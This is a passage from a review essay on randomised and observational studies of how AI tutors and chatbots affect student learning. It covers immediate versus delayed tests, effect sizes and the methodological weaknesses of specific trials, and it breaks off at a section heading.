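The older programs could respond only to errors and requests that their designers had anticipated. If Ines had divided by the wrong price because she thought "original" meant "newest", a prewritten hint to use the original price could have left her just as confused. An AI tutor can ask her what she thinks the word means. This might raise AI tutors' results above the range for older programs, especially for students whose mistakes are unusual.

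Some older systems held typed conversations with students. AutoTutor, developed at the University of Memphis, prompted students to explain ideas in computing or physics and responded to what they wrote. Students using programs with this finer-grained help scored an average of 0.63 SD higher than students taught conventionally. But Kulik and Fletcher found an average advantage of only 0.18 SD in six reports on such systems where the comparison students had read similar material without the full dialogue or watched recordings of other students' sessions. Most of the benefit may have come from good explanations rather than from the conversation. Those programs were far worse at interpreting language than current models are, so the result may not apply to AI tutors, but the comparison is worth repeating with one.

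AI tutors also have weaknesses that the older software mostly lacked. Designers could check every hint in Cognitive Tutor before a student saw it, whereas a language model writes its explanations during the session and can get them wrong. Students could sometimes get the answer from an older program by clicking through its hints, but a chatbot can also write their essays and do their homework in other subjects. Cognitive Tutor chose the next problem and didn't let students move on until they had reached its standard. A general chatbot usually lets students decide what to practise and when to stop, and those who misjudge their own learning may decide badly.

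Tutoring software also changes much faster now. Pane and colleagues could test one algebra course for two years and still tell schools something about the product they would be buying. The model behind an AI tutor may be replaced several times in that period, and Khan Academy changed how Khanmigo opened on students' screens partway through the Tennessee trial. A developer can always object that a disappointing result came from an old version, which may be true, but the same objection applies to favorable results.

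## Experiments that take the AI away before the test

Students usually had to be patient to get an answer from older tutoring programs, but a general chatbot gives one as soon as they ask. To find out how this affects learning, researchers have some people practise with an AI and others without one, then give everyone the same test with no AI.

Most of these tests come minutes after the practice, so a good result doesn't show that the learning lasted. A bad result isn't conclusive either, because harder practice can lower scores at first and raise them later, as it did for Roediger and Karpicke's students. But AI answers make practice easier, so there is little reason to expect a similar recovery.

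### How an answer can replace learning

Suppose Ines returns to the problem of the coat whose price rises from $40 to $50, and she isn't sure which price to divide by. Working alone, she has to try to remember, and the effort of recalling something makes it easier to recall next time. If she divides by the new price and then sees that her answer is wrong, she has a specific mistake to find, and she may work out for herself why the increase has to be compared with the old price. Psychologists call this self-explanation, and it could help her later with a less familiar problem, such as finding a coat's original price from its sale price.

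If a student pastes a question into a chatbot, she gets the answer and a clear explanation without working through it herself. She may read the explanation and agree with every line, but following a method is much easier than producing it, and she won't find out that she can't produce it until she has to do so without the chatbot.

She may also become less willing to keep trying. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) suggest in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* that instant answers change people's sense of how long a problem should take, so working alone starts to feel unusually slow and hard. They add that people who rarely solve anything alone don't find out what they can do. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments measured only how often people gave up, not why they did.

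### The Turkish high-school trial

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known trial. Nearly 1,000 students from about 50 classrooms in grades 9 to 11 took part at a large high school in Turkey in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, students practised a topic and then took an exam on it without help.

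One group practised without AI. Another had a plain chat window running GPT-4. A third had a guarded tutor running the same model, with hints designed by teachers. Compared with the students who had no AI, the other two groups did as follows:

| Group | Practice score, with AI | Exam score, without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Plain GPT-4 | 48% higher | 17% lower (about −0.19 SD) |
| Guarded tutor | 127% higher | no detectable difference (about −0.01 SD) |

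A loss of 0.19 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 42nd, which is a large drop for such short sessions. The guarded tutor more than doubled practice scores but did not raise exam scores, so anyone who judged it by practice scores alone would have thought it very effective.

Asking the students how much they had learned would not have given a reliable answer. Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's magazine, reports that students who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning.

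In this trial, students with the guarded tutor did about 0.18 SD better on the exam than students with plain GPT-4, and people often cite the trial as evidence that guardrails work. That comparison matters to a school whose students already use ChatGPT for their homework. But a school whose students practise without AI would have gained nothing on this exam by buying the guarded tutor.

Nobody knows why the guarded tutor didn't help. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) suggests that students may have lost interest once they realised it wouldn't give them the answers, but that doesn't fit well with their high practice scores. The hints may instead have guided students so closely that they never had to choose the next step themselves. Students also took the exam in the same session as the practice, so it would have missed any benefit that takes longer to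 appear.

### Fractions, reading and giving up

Liu and colleagues ran three experiments with a total of 1,222 American adults recruited online. In the first, everyone worked through 12 fraction problems, and a randomly chosen group had GPT-5 in a sidebar. The AI already had each problem and its solution, so participants in this group could get the answer just by typing "answer?". Then the sidebar disappeared without warning, and everyone had three more problems to solve alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on getting answers right.

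The second experiment repeated this with some improvements, and the third used reading questions from practice materials for the SAT, the American college admissions test. These are the results on the final three problems, which everyone did without AI:

| Experiment | Solved, AI group | Solved, control group | Skipped, AI group | Skipped, control group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first version | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
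| Fractions, second version | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first result is almost certainly too large. Liu and colleagues excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems, because they wanted to study people who could do basic fractions. But someone in the AI group could reach three by copying the AI's answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. The control group had therefore lost many of its weakest members before the comparison.

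In the second version, the researchers instead checked everyone's skills with three easy problems before the AI appeared. They also gave the control group a sidebar with solutions to those problems and removed it before the test, in case losing a sidebar was disruptive. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 percentage points to 6, or 0.20 SD. This estimate is much better, and it is close to the one from the Turkish trial. The gap in the reading experiment was 0.42 SD, but only 168 people remained in the analysis, and the plausible range is 0.11 to 0.73.

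The evidence on persistence is weaker. The AI group skipped more problems in all three experiments, but the first version of the fractions experiment had the flawed comparison, and the difference in the second version could easily be due to chance. Participants also had little reason to persist, since they earned the same whether they tried or not. A student taking a graded exam might be just as annoyed to lose the AI but still keep going.

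At the end of the second fractions experiment, the researchers asked people in the AI group how they had used the AI. The 61 percent who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent of the final problems. The 27 percent who said they had asked for hints or clarification solved 76 percent, about the same as the control group. Asking for hints was associated with avoiding the loss, much like using the guarded tutor in Turkey, but not with any gain.

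These people chose for themselves how to use the AI, so asking for answers may not have caused the loss. The remaining 12 percent said they hadn't used it at all, and they solved 89 percent of the final problems. The control group, which also practised without AI, solved only 77 percent. The people who ignored the AI were probably better at fractions or more determined to begin with, even though the groups' scores on the three easy problems hadn't differed significantly. The people who asked for hints may have differed from those who asked for answers in the same way.

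### Developers learning a new library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) found a larger loss among software developers. They recruited 52 developers, most of them junior, who knew the programming language Python but not Trio, a Python library for programs that handle several tasks at once. The developers had 35 minutes to write two features with Trio. Some had an AI assistant that could write the correct code on request. The researchers told everyone that a quiz would follow, but encouraged them to work as fast as possible.

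The developers who had the assistant averaged 50 percent on the quiz, compared with 67 percent for those who coded by hand, a difference of 0.74 standard deviations. Those with the assistant finished about two minutes faster, but that difference could be due to chance. With only 52 participants, the size of the learning loss is very uncertain, although a loss this large would rarely arise by chance alone.

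The details fit the idea that people learn from correcting their own mistakes. Those who coded by hand ran into more errors, including errors involving the concepts in the quiz, and the gap in scores was largest on questions about finding faults in code. Anthropic, which published the research, sells AI coding tools, but bias toward its own products is less of a concern here because the result is awkward for the company.

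Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they had worked. The seven developers who asked only conceptual questions and wrote the code themselves averaged 65 percent. The four who had the AI write everything averaged 39 percent. The highest average, 86 percent, came from developers who had the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked, but there were only two of them. These patterns are useful for deciding what to test next, but they can't show which approach teaches more, because stronger programmers may ask better questions.

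Experiments of this kind don't always find a loss. The undergraduates in Contractor and Reyes's experiment did better on tests taken without AI if they had been allowed to use it while studying.

### The "learning penalty" in a Chinese county

All of these experiments were short, and the researchers chose the AI. *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026) is an observational study of students who used AI however they liked for months or years. In June 2025 the education bureau of a county in central China asked 26,811 students in grades 7 to 12 when they had first used generative AI. Strömberg and colleagues compared the students' answers with up to 30 months of homework and exam records.

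They used a method called difference-in-differences, which compares changes instead of levels. Suppose some students' average score falls from 100 to 85 after they start using AI, while students who never use it go from 98 to 97 over the same months. The first group lost 15 points and the second lost 1, so the estimated effect of AI is −14 points. The method accounts for the groups' different starting levels, but it assumes their scores would have changed by the same amount if nobody had used AI.

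About six months after students started using AI, their homework scores were 18 percent higher, and their average time on an assignment had fallen from 64 minutes to about 45. Their scores on monthly closed-book exams were 20 percent lower. Scores on the entrance exams for high school and college fell more slowly, probably because those exams cover several years of work. The drop averaged about 7 percent across all AI users, but was 24 percent (high school) and 18 percent (college) among students who had started at least two years earlier. On the monthly exams, the drop ranged from about 5 percent for students who reported using AI less than an hour a week to about 30 percent for those who reported five hours or more.

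The World Bank's *A Warning Shot for Human Capital* calls this evidence alarming, but the effect is so large that it is hard to believe. The 20 percent fall in monthly scores equals 1.4 standard deviations (SD), enough to take a student from the 50th percentile to about the 8th. The effect is this large partly because averaging each student's marks over seven to nine subjects reduces the differences between students, which shrinks the standard deviation and inflates the effect size. For mathematics alone, the loss was 0.84 SD.

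Strömberg and colleagues point out that their percentages resemble the 17 percent loss in Turkey. But measured in standard deviations, the Chinese loss in mathematics is over four times as large as the Turkish loss, which was only 0.19 SD. They also calculate that the time saved on homework was only 5 or 6 percent of the students' weekly study time. To explain how such a small saving could lead to such a large loss, they argue that homework is unusually valuable practice, and that students who hand over their homework to AI probably hand over other work too.

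Ordinary loss of interest in school seems unlikely to explain the whole effect, though it could lead a student both to start using AI and to do worse in exams. Before students started using AI, their scores moved in parallel with those of students who never used it. Only five students who weren't using AI had a fall of this size over six months, even though hardly anyone was using it in 2022 and 2023.

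The starting dates are a weaker point, because students reported them from memory, sometimes years later, although their teachers had told them to look up when they registered their accounts. According to the estimates, AI had lowered the county's average exam score by 9.9 percent by June 2025. If so, the county should have fallen well behind similar places where fewer students used AI. Results from the province-wide entrance exams could provide an independent check on whether it did.

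Among students who had used AI for more than five months, 81 percent finished their homework faster than the fastest students without AI. They got high marks for homework and low marks in exams, as one would expect if they were copying. AI users who spent as long on homework as other students did about as well in exams. Again, the students chose how to use AI, and those who spent longer on homework may have differed in other ways, such as having watchful parents. The results still show that teachers can learn little from homework marks once most of the class has a chatbot. Among AI users with above-average homework scores, those with better scores tended to do worse in exams.

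### Steering learners to use the same AI differently

Researchers can directly test whether the way people use AI affects their learning by giving everyone the same AI and randomly choosing who gets instructions, limits or extra tasks that encourage better use. Contractor and Reyes found six experiments that do this.

Steering how learners used the AI raised later test scores in four of these experiments. In Bastani and colleagues' experiment, students whose tutor was instructed to withhold answers scored 0.18 SD higher than those who used plain GPT-4. Gallegos (2026) gave learners written guidance on how to use the AI, which raised scores by 0.22 SD. Kreijkes and colleagues (2026) had secondary-school students take notes while using it for reading tasks, which raised scores by 0.13 to 0.14 SD. Hou and colleagues (2026) had learners follow a structured sequence of prompts and found a gain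 of 0.78 SD. This gain is so much larger than the others that it needs replication before anyone relies on it.

The other two found no benefit. Bassner and colleagues (2026) compared ChatGPT with a tutor designed to support students step by step, and the two produced similar gains in knowledge. Franco, Irmert and Isaksson (2026) had 572 people study a new topic with web browsing alone, with AI, or with AI and written guidance on using it, and then take an exam without AI. Access to AI made no difference overall. The guidance made people less likely to paste questions into the AI, but it didn't raise their exam scores.

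People who pasted heavily in that experiment scored below the average of the group without AI. If pasting had caused their low scores, guidance that reduced pasting should have helped. Perhaps the guidance didn't reduce it enough, or didn't reach the people who pasted most. It may also be that people who were struggling pasted more and would have done badly anyway. Because of that possibility, the comparisons between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers, or between fast and slow homework, can't replace random assignment.

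Another way to steer people is to make help expensive. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with an AI that charged either a low or a high price for help, and then alone again. Between the first and last rounds, people without AI improved by 1.95 points, those with expensive help by 1.66 and those with cheap help by 1.32. This order is consistent with getting help displacing practice, but the evidence is weak. Even the largest gap, between no AI and cheap help, would arise by chance almost one time in ten if the AI made no difference.

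Together, these experiments make it fairly likely that how people use AI affects what they learn. Most of the gains from steering people toward better use are around 0.1 to 0.2 SD. These gains are measured against worse use of the same AI, so they don't show that using AI well is better than not using it, and in the experiment in Turkey it wasn't better.

### The assistance dilemma

Showing beginners how to solve a problem often works better than leaving them to struggle. Koedinger and Aleven (2007), who studied Cognitive Tutor, called the problem of how much help to give the "assistance dilemma". Too much help takes away useful practice, but students who get too little can waste a lesson on a step they can't work out.

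The strongest evidence for giving solutions comes from research on worked examples, which show every step of a problem and its answer. In algebra experiments in the 1980s, Sweller and Cooper had some students study worked examples between problems while others solved all the problems themselves. Those who studied examples solved similar problems faster and with fewer mistakes. The usual explanation is that beginners searching for a solution have little attention left for noticing how the method works. Later research found that the advantage shrinks as students become more skilled, and can reverse. A full solution might therefore help Ines on her first day of learning percentages but hold her back a few weeks later.

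AI-written solutions can help people learn in the same way. Pardos and Bhandari (2024), in *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*, tested ChatGPT's worked solutions as help on mathematics problems with 274 people. Those who got them improved by 17 percent, compared with under 2 percent for people who got no help, which is an easy standard to beat. Help written by human tutors produced smaller gains than ChatGPT's, though the difference could be due to chance.

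A tutor that only asks questions can give too little help. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Aysa Fan, 2026) describes a semester-long trial in which Alsaiari and colleagues gave 329 students different kinds of AI feedback. Students who were told directly what to fix had about three times the odds of revising their work as students who got only prompts to reflect on it. Beginners often didn't know what to do with those prompts. Revising doesn't prove that a student learned, but students who don't act on feedback are unlikely to learn from it.

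These findings conflict less with the losses in the other experiments than they seem to. In Liu and colleagues' fraction experiments, anyone who submitted a wrong answer immediately saw the correct solution, whether or not they had AI. So the control group also got answers, but only after trying the problem. The Harvard physics students who did better with active teaching also tried each problem before seeing the solution.

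An AI tutor could follow the same order by letting Ines try the coat problem first, showing her the full solution if she got it wrong, and then giving her a similar problem to solve alone. Oreopoulos and colleagues built a related rule into their practice software. Some students had to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on, so asking the AI for one answer wouldn't be enough.

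## Experiments that test again after a delay

A test given minutes after a lesson measures what students know before most of their forgetting happens. People who don't review new material forget it fastest in the first hours and days. Hermann Ebbinghaus described this pattern, now called the forgetting curve, in 1885.

How people study can affect how fast they forget, so an immediate test may not show which method is best for lasting learning. Suppose one method teaches a student 16 facts, and each week she forgets half of what she still remembers. Another method teaches her 12, and each week she forgets a quarter. The first method looks better right after the lesson, but a week later she remembers 8 facts from the first and 9 from the second. After two weeks she remembers 4 from the first and about 7 from the second.

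Akgun and Toker (2025), in *Short-Term Gains, Long-Term Gaps*, found a similar change of order with ChatGPT. They randomly assigned university students to work on questions about data privacy with ChatGPT, Google, an electronic textbook or no resources at all. The 123 students who completed the study took a quiz without help right after each task and another test three weeks after the last one. These are the average scores for the first task, which covered basic facts and definitions:

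| Resource | Right after the task | About three weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 82.6 | 65.5 |
| Google | 79.1 | 67.8 |
| Electronic textbook | 66.0 | 67.6 |
| None | 60.2 | 59.3 |

On the later test, the ChatGPT group fell from first place to third, although the top three were so close that their order means little. Its lead of almost 17 points over the textbook group had disappeared. On the second task, which asked students to apply what they knew, the ChatGPT group kept most of its lead over students with no resources (20 points at first, 19 later). Only the later test could show that the immediate quiz results were misleading for the first task and fairly accurate for the second.

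A low score on a delayed test can mean that students forgot faster or that they learned less to begin with. *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) can distinguish between the two because it tests people twice. About 55 people wrote code with or without AI and then answered questions about it. The AI group wrote better code (89 percent against 69) but remembered less of it immediately afterwards (41 percent against 53). The gap was about the same 48 hours later, so the AI group had learned less and then forgotten at a similar rate to the other group.

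Few experiments on AI tutors include a delayed test. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of the field, calls the evidence for durable transfer far thinner than the evidence for short-term results. Even good recent experiments often test learners only on the first day. In *Turning Errors into Successes*, Asher, Cao and Carvalho (2026) had 400 adults practise writing equations for fencing problems. Participants whose AI tutor questioned them after each mistake until they could correct it scored 0.24 SD higher than those who read explanations. But they took the test in the same session, which lasted about 20 minutes, so the advantage could fade within a week, or grow if correcting one's own mistakes is a desirable difficulty.

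### A week after studying with ChatGPT

In spring 2025, Contractor and Reyes ran an experiment with a one-week delay. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic (blockchain, carbon capture or the gene-editing method CRISPR) and write an essay on it. They randomly chose which students could use AI, and gave those students an ordinary ChatGPT account with no special tutoring instructions. Everyone then took a five-question test without help.

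About a week later, 97 percent of the students came back for a ten-question test and a second essay, both without AI. Nobody had told them to expect more tests, and none of them reported studying the topic in between.

| Unassisted test | Score without AI access | Gain from AI access | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right after studying | 56.3% | 7.2 points | 0.28 SD |
| A week later | 50.0% | 3.9 points | 0.21 SD |

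The later gain is less certain than the first. If AI access had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 7 percent of the time (p = 0.068). Graders who didn't know which group a student belonged to also rated the AI group's second essays 0.24 SD higher. That estimate is about as uncertain as the one for the test.

These are intention-to-treat estimates, and only about two-thirds of the students with a ChatGPT account used it. The effect on users was 0.41 SD at first and 0.30 SD a week later.

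The fixed study time may explain why these students gained when many in other experiments lost. Both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task, but students with AI spent less of that time writing and more reading and searching. A student doing homework could use the AI to finish early instead. Contractor and Reyes make this point and don't conclude that widespread use of AI would raise learning overall.

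Students who could use AI enjoyed the task slightly more, by about 0.6 points on a ten-point scale, but didn't rate their own knowledge any higher. A survey about learning would therefore have missed the gain. At the end of the experiment, students who had worked without AI guessed that AI would have raised their score on the second test by 25.5 points. Those who had been allowed to use AI guessed 3.0, close to the measured 3.9.

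In the chat logs, 61 percent of AI users worked with the AI, mostly by asking it to explain things, while 9 percent had it do the work for them and 27 percent did both. Students who had the AI do the work handed in first essays rated 1.5 SD above those of students without AI, but their second essays were rated 0.14 SD below. Their test scores went from 0.29 SD above to 0.24 SD below. Students who had worked with the AI went from 0.34 SD above to 0.24 SD above. This fits the idea that copying an answer replaces learning, but the 9 percent is only about six people, and they chose how to use the AI.

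### How much of the gain survived

In points, 54 percent of the gain survived the week (3.9 ÷ 7.2). In standard deviations, 75 percent did (0.213 ÷ 0.285, before rounding). Both figures are correct, and they differ because scores were more spread out on the first test. The results imply an SD of about 25 points on the first test and 18 on the second:

7.2 ÷ 25 ≈ 0.28 and 3.9 ÷ 18 ≈ 0.21

Most of this difference in spread probably comes from the length of the tests. On a test with only five questions, one lucky guess adds 20 points to a score. If every student had the same 56 percent chance of getting each question right, luck alone would produce an SD of about 22 points. With ten questions and a 50 percent chance, it would produce an SD of about 16 points. The longer test had less noise, which made the same gain in points look larger in SD units.

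The 54 percent doesn't measure memory alone either, because the second test had different questions, which may have been harder or easier. A careful report would give both figures and the number of questions on each test.

Students with AI access also cheated more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that this accounts for 17 to 22 percent of the immediate gain. They found no cheating on the test a week later. Without the estimated effect of cheating, the immediate gain was about 6 points, of which 65 to 70 percent remained a week later. In any case, the difference between the immediate and delayed gains could easily be due to chance (p = 0.32), so the results don't show that any of the gain faded.

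### Mastery in the software and on a later test

Oreopoulos and colleagues ran a much larger experiment with a delayed test in March 2026, with nearly 7,000 middle-school students around Chattanooga, Tennessee. For one class period, students used NUMI, practice software with videos, exercises and worked solutions. The software randomly gave half of them a guarded tutor, which offered first steps and talked them through their mistakes. Separately, it required a random half of all the students to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on.

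It also randomly gave each student one of two topics to practise. About a week later, 90 percent of the students took a four-question test in class, with two questions on each topic. Each of them answered questions on one topic they had practised and one they hadn't, which helps separate what the practice taught them from what they already knew.

Inside the software, the three-in-a-row rule looked like a great success. Without AI, it raised the share of students who reached three correct answers in a row on the first exercise by 28.7 percentage points, from about 30 percent to 58 percent. They also attempted almost twice as many questions. The test a week later showed no such improvement:

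| Group | Correct on practised topic | Correct on other topic |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, no rule | 39.0% | 33.6% |
| Rule only | 37.0% | 32.2% |
| AI only | 37.0% | 32.3% |
| AI and rule | 39.2% | 33.1% |

Some students may have got three right in a row by luck or by repeating nearly identical problems, and others may have understood the method and then forgotten it. The rule left students less time for the second exercise, but that can't fully explain the result, because they did no better on the first exercise either.

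Oreopoulos and colleagues find the result for the first exercise most encouraging among students who had to follow the rule. Those with AI got the matching test question right 40.2 percent of the time, compared with 37.0 percent for those without. The two groups did almost equally well on the equivalent question from the other topic. The gain of about 3 points is small, but close to the 4 points that practice without AI or the rule added on that exercise.

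This evidence is weak, though, because the p-value is 0.065, the result rests on a single question per student, and it is one of several comparisons in the study. Across both practised questions, students with the AI and the three-in-a-row rule did about as well as students with neither (39.2 and 39.0 percent). A school that already uses the rule might gain a little by adding the AI, but a school with neither has no clear reason to expect a gain from adopting both.

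The AI did change how students practised. After a mistake, students following the rule were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get their next attempt right if they had the AI, but they took almost three minutes longer to reach a correct answer. One class period is too short to tell whether, over several weeks, better recovery from mistakes would add up to a larger gain or the extra time would cancel out the benefit.

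### Tests after six or seven weeks

Barcaui, in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch* (2025), reports one of the longest delays so far. In Brazil, 120 business students had two weeks to prepare a ten-minute presentation on a topic in artificial intelligence. Half could use ChatGPT, and the other half were told to avoid AI. On a surprise test 45 days later, the ChatGPT group averaged 57.5 percent and the other group 68.5 percent, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations.

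The long delay and the surprise test are strengths, but the study has serious weaknesses. Only 85 of the 120 students took the test, and nobody checked whether the comparison group had stayed away from AI. Each student had prepared only one topic, but the test covered all the topics, so the way a student researched that one topic seems unlikely to have made such a large difference to the overall score.

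The ChatGPT group also reported studying for 3.2 hours, compared with 5.8 hours for the others. Adjusting for study time reduces the gap from 11 points to 6.5, but students estimated their own hours, and the published figures for those hours are inconsistent. The reported averages and spreads imply a t-statistic (a measure of how clearly two groups differ) of about 11, while the article gives 4.9. Even with accurate records, the question here would differ from Contractor and Reyes's, because they held study time fixed. Students could learn more per hour with ChatGPT and still end up knowing less if they study for half as long.

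Barcaui's study can't distinguish faster forgetting from weaker initial learning, because it had no test right after the presentations. Barcaui concludes that the ChatGPT group forgot faster and illustrates this with two forgetting curves, but both curves start at 100 percent, which the study didn't measure.

Students may keep practicing during a long gap between tests. Akgun and Toker (2026), in *Do Gains from Generative AI–Enabled Adaptive Pretesting Persist?*, followed 89 statistics students for seven weeks, and all of them had three more practice sessions with an AI in that time. Students whose AI made them recall the material and adapted its questions to their answers averaged 78 percent on the final test. Those who got a fixed list of questions averaged 75 percent, and those who asked the AI whatever they liked averaged 67 percent.

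This result is useful evidence for building recall practice into an AI tutor. The adaptive group outscored the group that directed its own study by 0.92 SD, though with about 30 students per group, the true difference could be much smaller. The experiment doesn't show that students remember what they learned seven weeks earlier without practice. Every student used AI, so it also can't show whether practice with AI works better than practice without it. Baseline scores were unrelated to final scores, which is odd for two versions of the same test and suggests that the scores were noisy.

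School and college records can cover longer periods, though without random assignment. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* also compares mathematics results before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. On word problems, which students can easily give to a chatbot, scores rose in unsupervised work and fell in supervised assessments. Copying during practice would explain this pattern, but the researchers inferred AI use from the timing and the type of problem, and other things changed in those years too.

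### What a fading gain means

Gains from educational programmes often shrink after the programmes end, and gains from AI tutors may too. Bailey and colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Persistence and Fade-Out of Educational-Intervention Effects* (2020) and concluded that this fade-out is widespread and not just a result of how tests are scored, but that some effects often last. Hart and colleagues (2024) pooled 86 randomised trials of programmes for children and adolescents. Programmes with larger effects at the end tended to have larger effects later, but less of the original effect remained after one to two years than after six to twelve months.

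A gap in scores can shrink because the comparison group catches up, even if the tutored students remember what they learned. Suppose an AI tutor teaches Ines's class percentages in October, and another class learns them from its teacher in March. By April the two classes may score the same even if Ines's class has forgotten nothing. Her class would still have learned percentages five months earlier, which is valuable if it used that time to learn something else but not worth much if it waited for the other class to catch up.

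Comparing each group's scores over time can help separate the two cases. If the tutored students' scores fall on equally hard tests, they are probably forgetting. If their scores hold steady while the control group's rise, the control group is catching up. In Contractor and Reyes's experiment, both groups' scores fell, which suggests forgetting, although the two tests may have differed in difficulty.

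Forgotten material is also usually quicker to relearn than it was to learn the first time. If by June Ines can no longer calculate a percentage change, ten minutes of review might restore the skill, while a classmate who never learned it would need a full lesson. Both would get the same low score on an ordinary delayed test. A researcher could measure the difference by giving everyone the same short review and testing them again.

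Bailey and colleagues found that how long a gain lasts depends partly on the kind of skill and on whether later schooling builds on it. Students will probably remember percentages longer if the next unit uses them. A gain that fades in a school that never returns to the topic might have lasted in one that does, so a developer could reasonably add review sessions before abandoning the tutor. But it would be a mistake to keep advertising the immediate gain as what students will retain.

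### Choosing the delay

The most useful delay depends on when students will need the knowledge. If Ines's next unit starts in four weeks and relies on percentages, a test in four weeks is more informative than one tomorrow. The best test may be months away for a school that cares about an exam in May.

A delay of a few days can be too short to test lasting learning. *An Experimental Evaluation of an AI-Powered Interactive Learning Platform* (2025) describes a test of Learn Your Way, a Google product that presents textbook material in several formats. Students took one recall test right after studying and another three to seven days later, and they had forgotten almost nothing. This gives a school little information about how they would do after a month.

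An immediate test is a form of recall practice, like the kind that helped Roediger and Karpicke's students, so it can slow the forgetting that researchers want to measure. One solution is to give the immediate test to a random half of each group and the delayed test to everyone. The scores of those who took only the delayed test then show how much students remember without the extra practice.

Both tests should also take place under the same conditions. *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026) tested short lessons on how to use AI for learning. Programming students took the first test at home, where they could use chatbots, and the delayed test about six weeks later, on paper in a supervised exam. The delayed test is a good measure of what they could do alone, but a fall in scores between the two could come from losing access to AI as easily as from forgetting.

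Longer delays make it harder to keep the groups comparable, because students drop out, get other teaching and start using AI on their own. Contractor and Reyes, who held back most of the payment until the second session, lost 3 percent of their students in a week, while Barcaui lost 29 percent in 45 days. Putting the delayed test in a normal class or final exam should help.

Some researchers skip the delayed test because of its cost or because AI models change so fast. *StudentBench* (2026), a comparison of AI and human tutors involving 2,383 adults, gives both reasons for measuring only immediate gains. But a month's delay is short compared with the time it takes to run and publish a study of that size, and the researchers could have retested only some of the participants. With 500 chosen at random, split evenly between two kinds of tutoring, they would have had about an 80% chance of detecting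 a difference of 0.25 SD if nearly all 500 returned.

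## Short trials against teachers, human tutors and web search

The measured effect of an AI tutor, like that of older tutoring software, depends heavily on what the comparison group did. *StudentBench*, which had two comparison groups, shows this well. Its participants practised for the GRE, an American graduate school admissions test. They spent an hour with an AI tutor, with a human tutor on a video call, or watching educational videos unrelated to the test. Then everyone answered new questions without help.

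The AI group gained 6.15 percentage points more than the people who watched videos, and 0.58 points less than the people with human tutors, a gap that could easily be due to chance. One standard deviation of the gains was about 16 points, so an hour of AI tutoring had an effect of about 0.38 SD compared with videos and almost none compared with human tutoring. No group spent the hour solving practice problems alone, so the trial didn't measure what the AI adds to solo practice.

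### An AI tutor against a Harvard physics class

Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller, who teach physics at Harvard, tested an AI tutor against Kestin's own active-learning class, a much stronger comparison than unrelated videos. They ran the crossover trial in autumn 2023 with 194 students taking physics for the life sciences, and published it as *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (2025). In the first week, one group learned about surface tension in class while the other learned about it from the AI tutor in their dorms. The next week, the groups swapped for a lesson on fluid flow.

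Active learning had already outperformed lectures in the Harvard experiment by Deslauriers and colleagues. A teaching specialist, writing in the University of Virginia's *AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning in Introductory Physics*, was glad that Kestin and Miller had not compared the AI tutor with lectures, which would have been easier to outperform.

On a brief test right after the lesson, students averaged 4.4 points with the AI tutor and 3.6 after the class. The Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports that the AI group learned about twice as much. That would mean students started at about 2.8 points and gained roughly 1.6 with the AI tutor and 0.8 in the class.

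*AI tutoring vs. active learning in physics* (2025), an economics lecturer's commentary on an early version of the paper, gives the effect as 0.63 SD after adjustment for earlier results. An AI-assisted summary by Shimabukuro (2025) gives a range of 0.73 to 1.3 SD for the published version, which allows for students who got the top mark and might have scored higher on a longer test. Students also felt more engaged and motivated with the AI tutor, so in this case choosing a method by student survey would have meant choosing the one with the higher test scores.

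Kestin kept much of the teaching the same in both lessons. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, students worked through the same activities, and the AI tutor had the correct solutions and the feedback notes that Kestin planned to use in class. The tutor revealed one step at a time and encouraged students to try first.

But the groups differed in more than their use of AI. Students in their dorms worked alone and at their own pace, and got answers to their own questions. They typically spent 49 minutes on the lesson, compared with an assumed 60 in class. Miller thinks pace matters a good deal, because a class can bore students who know the material and lose those who don't. A booklet with the same problems and step-by-step solutions would also have let students set their own pace. The trial had no group that used one, so it can't show how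 much of the gain came from the conversation with the AI.

In *What Are We Buying When We Buy an AI Tutor?*, Potkalitsky credits the teaching method rather than the technology. He borrows Richard Clark's 1983 comparison of teaching media to a delivery truck, which doesn't change the nutritional value of the groceries it carries. This is a good warning to schools that expect the same result from any chatbot. It explains the Harvard result less well, because both lessons used much the same method and students still did better with the AI lesson.

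The result is good evidence that a carefully prepared AI tutor can introduce a new topic to strong students. It is little evidence about a whole course, because each student had only one AI lesson, the researchers built the tests around the material, and they supervised the dorm sessions over Zoom, so students didn't have to choose to use the tutor. The researchers could also have tested for lasting learning. Each group had learned one topic from the AI and the other in class, so a few questions on both topics a month later would have shown whether the advantage remained.

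Kestin would use the tutor to prepare students for his classes, not to replace them. He has found it promising for basic homework problems but not for advanced ones. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) found smaller gains of 0.26 to 0.32 SD over whole terms when instructors designed AI tools for their own courses.

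### Human tutors and supervised AI on Eedi

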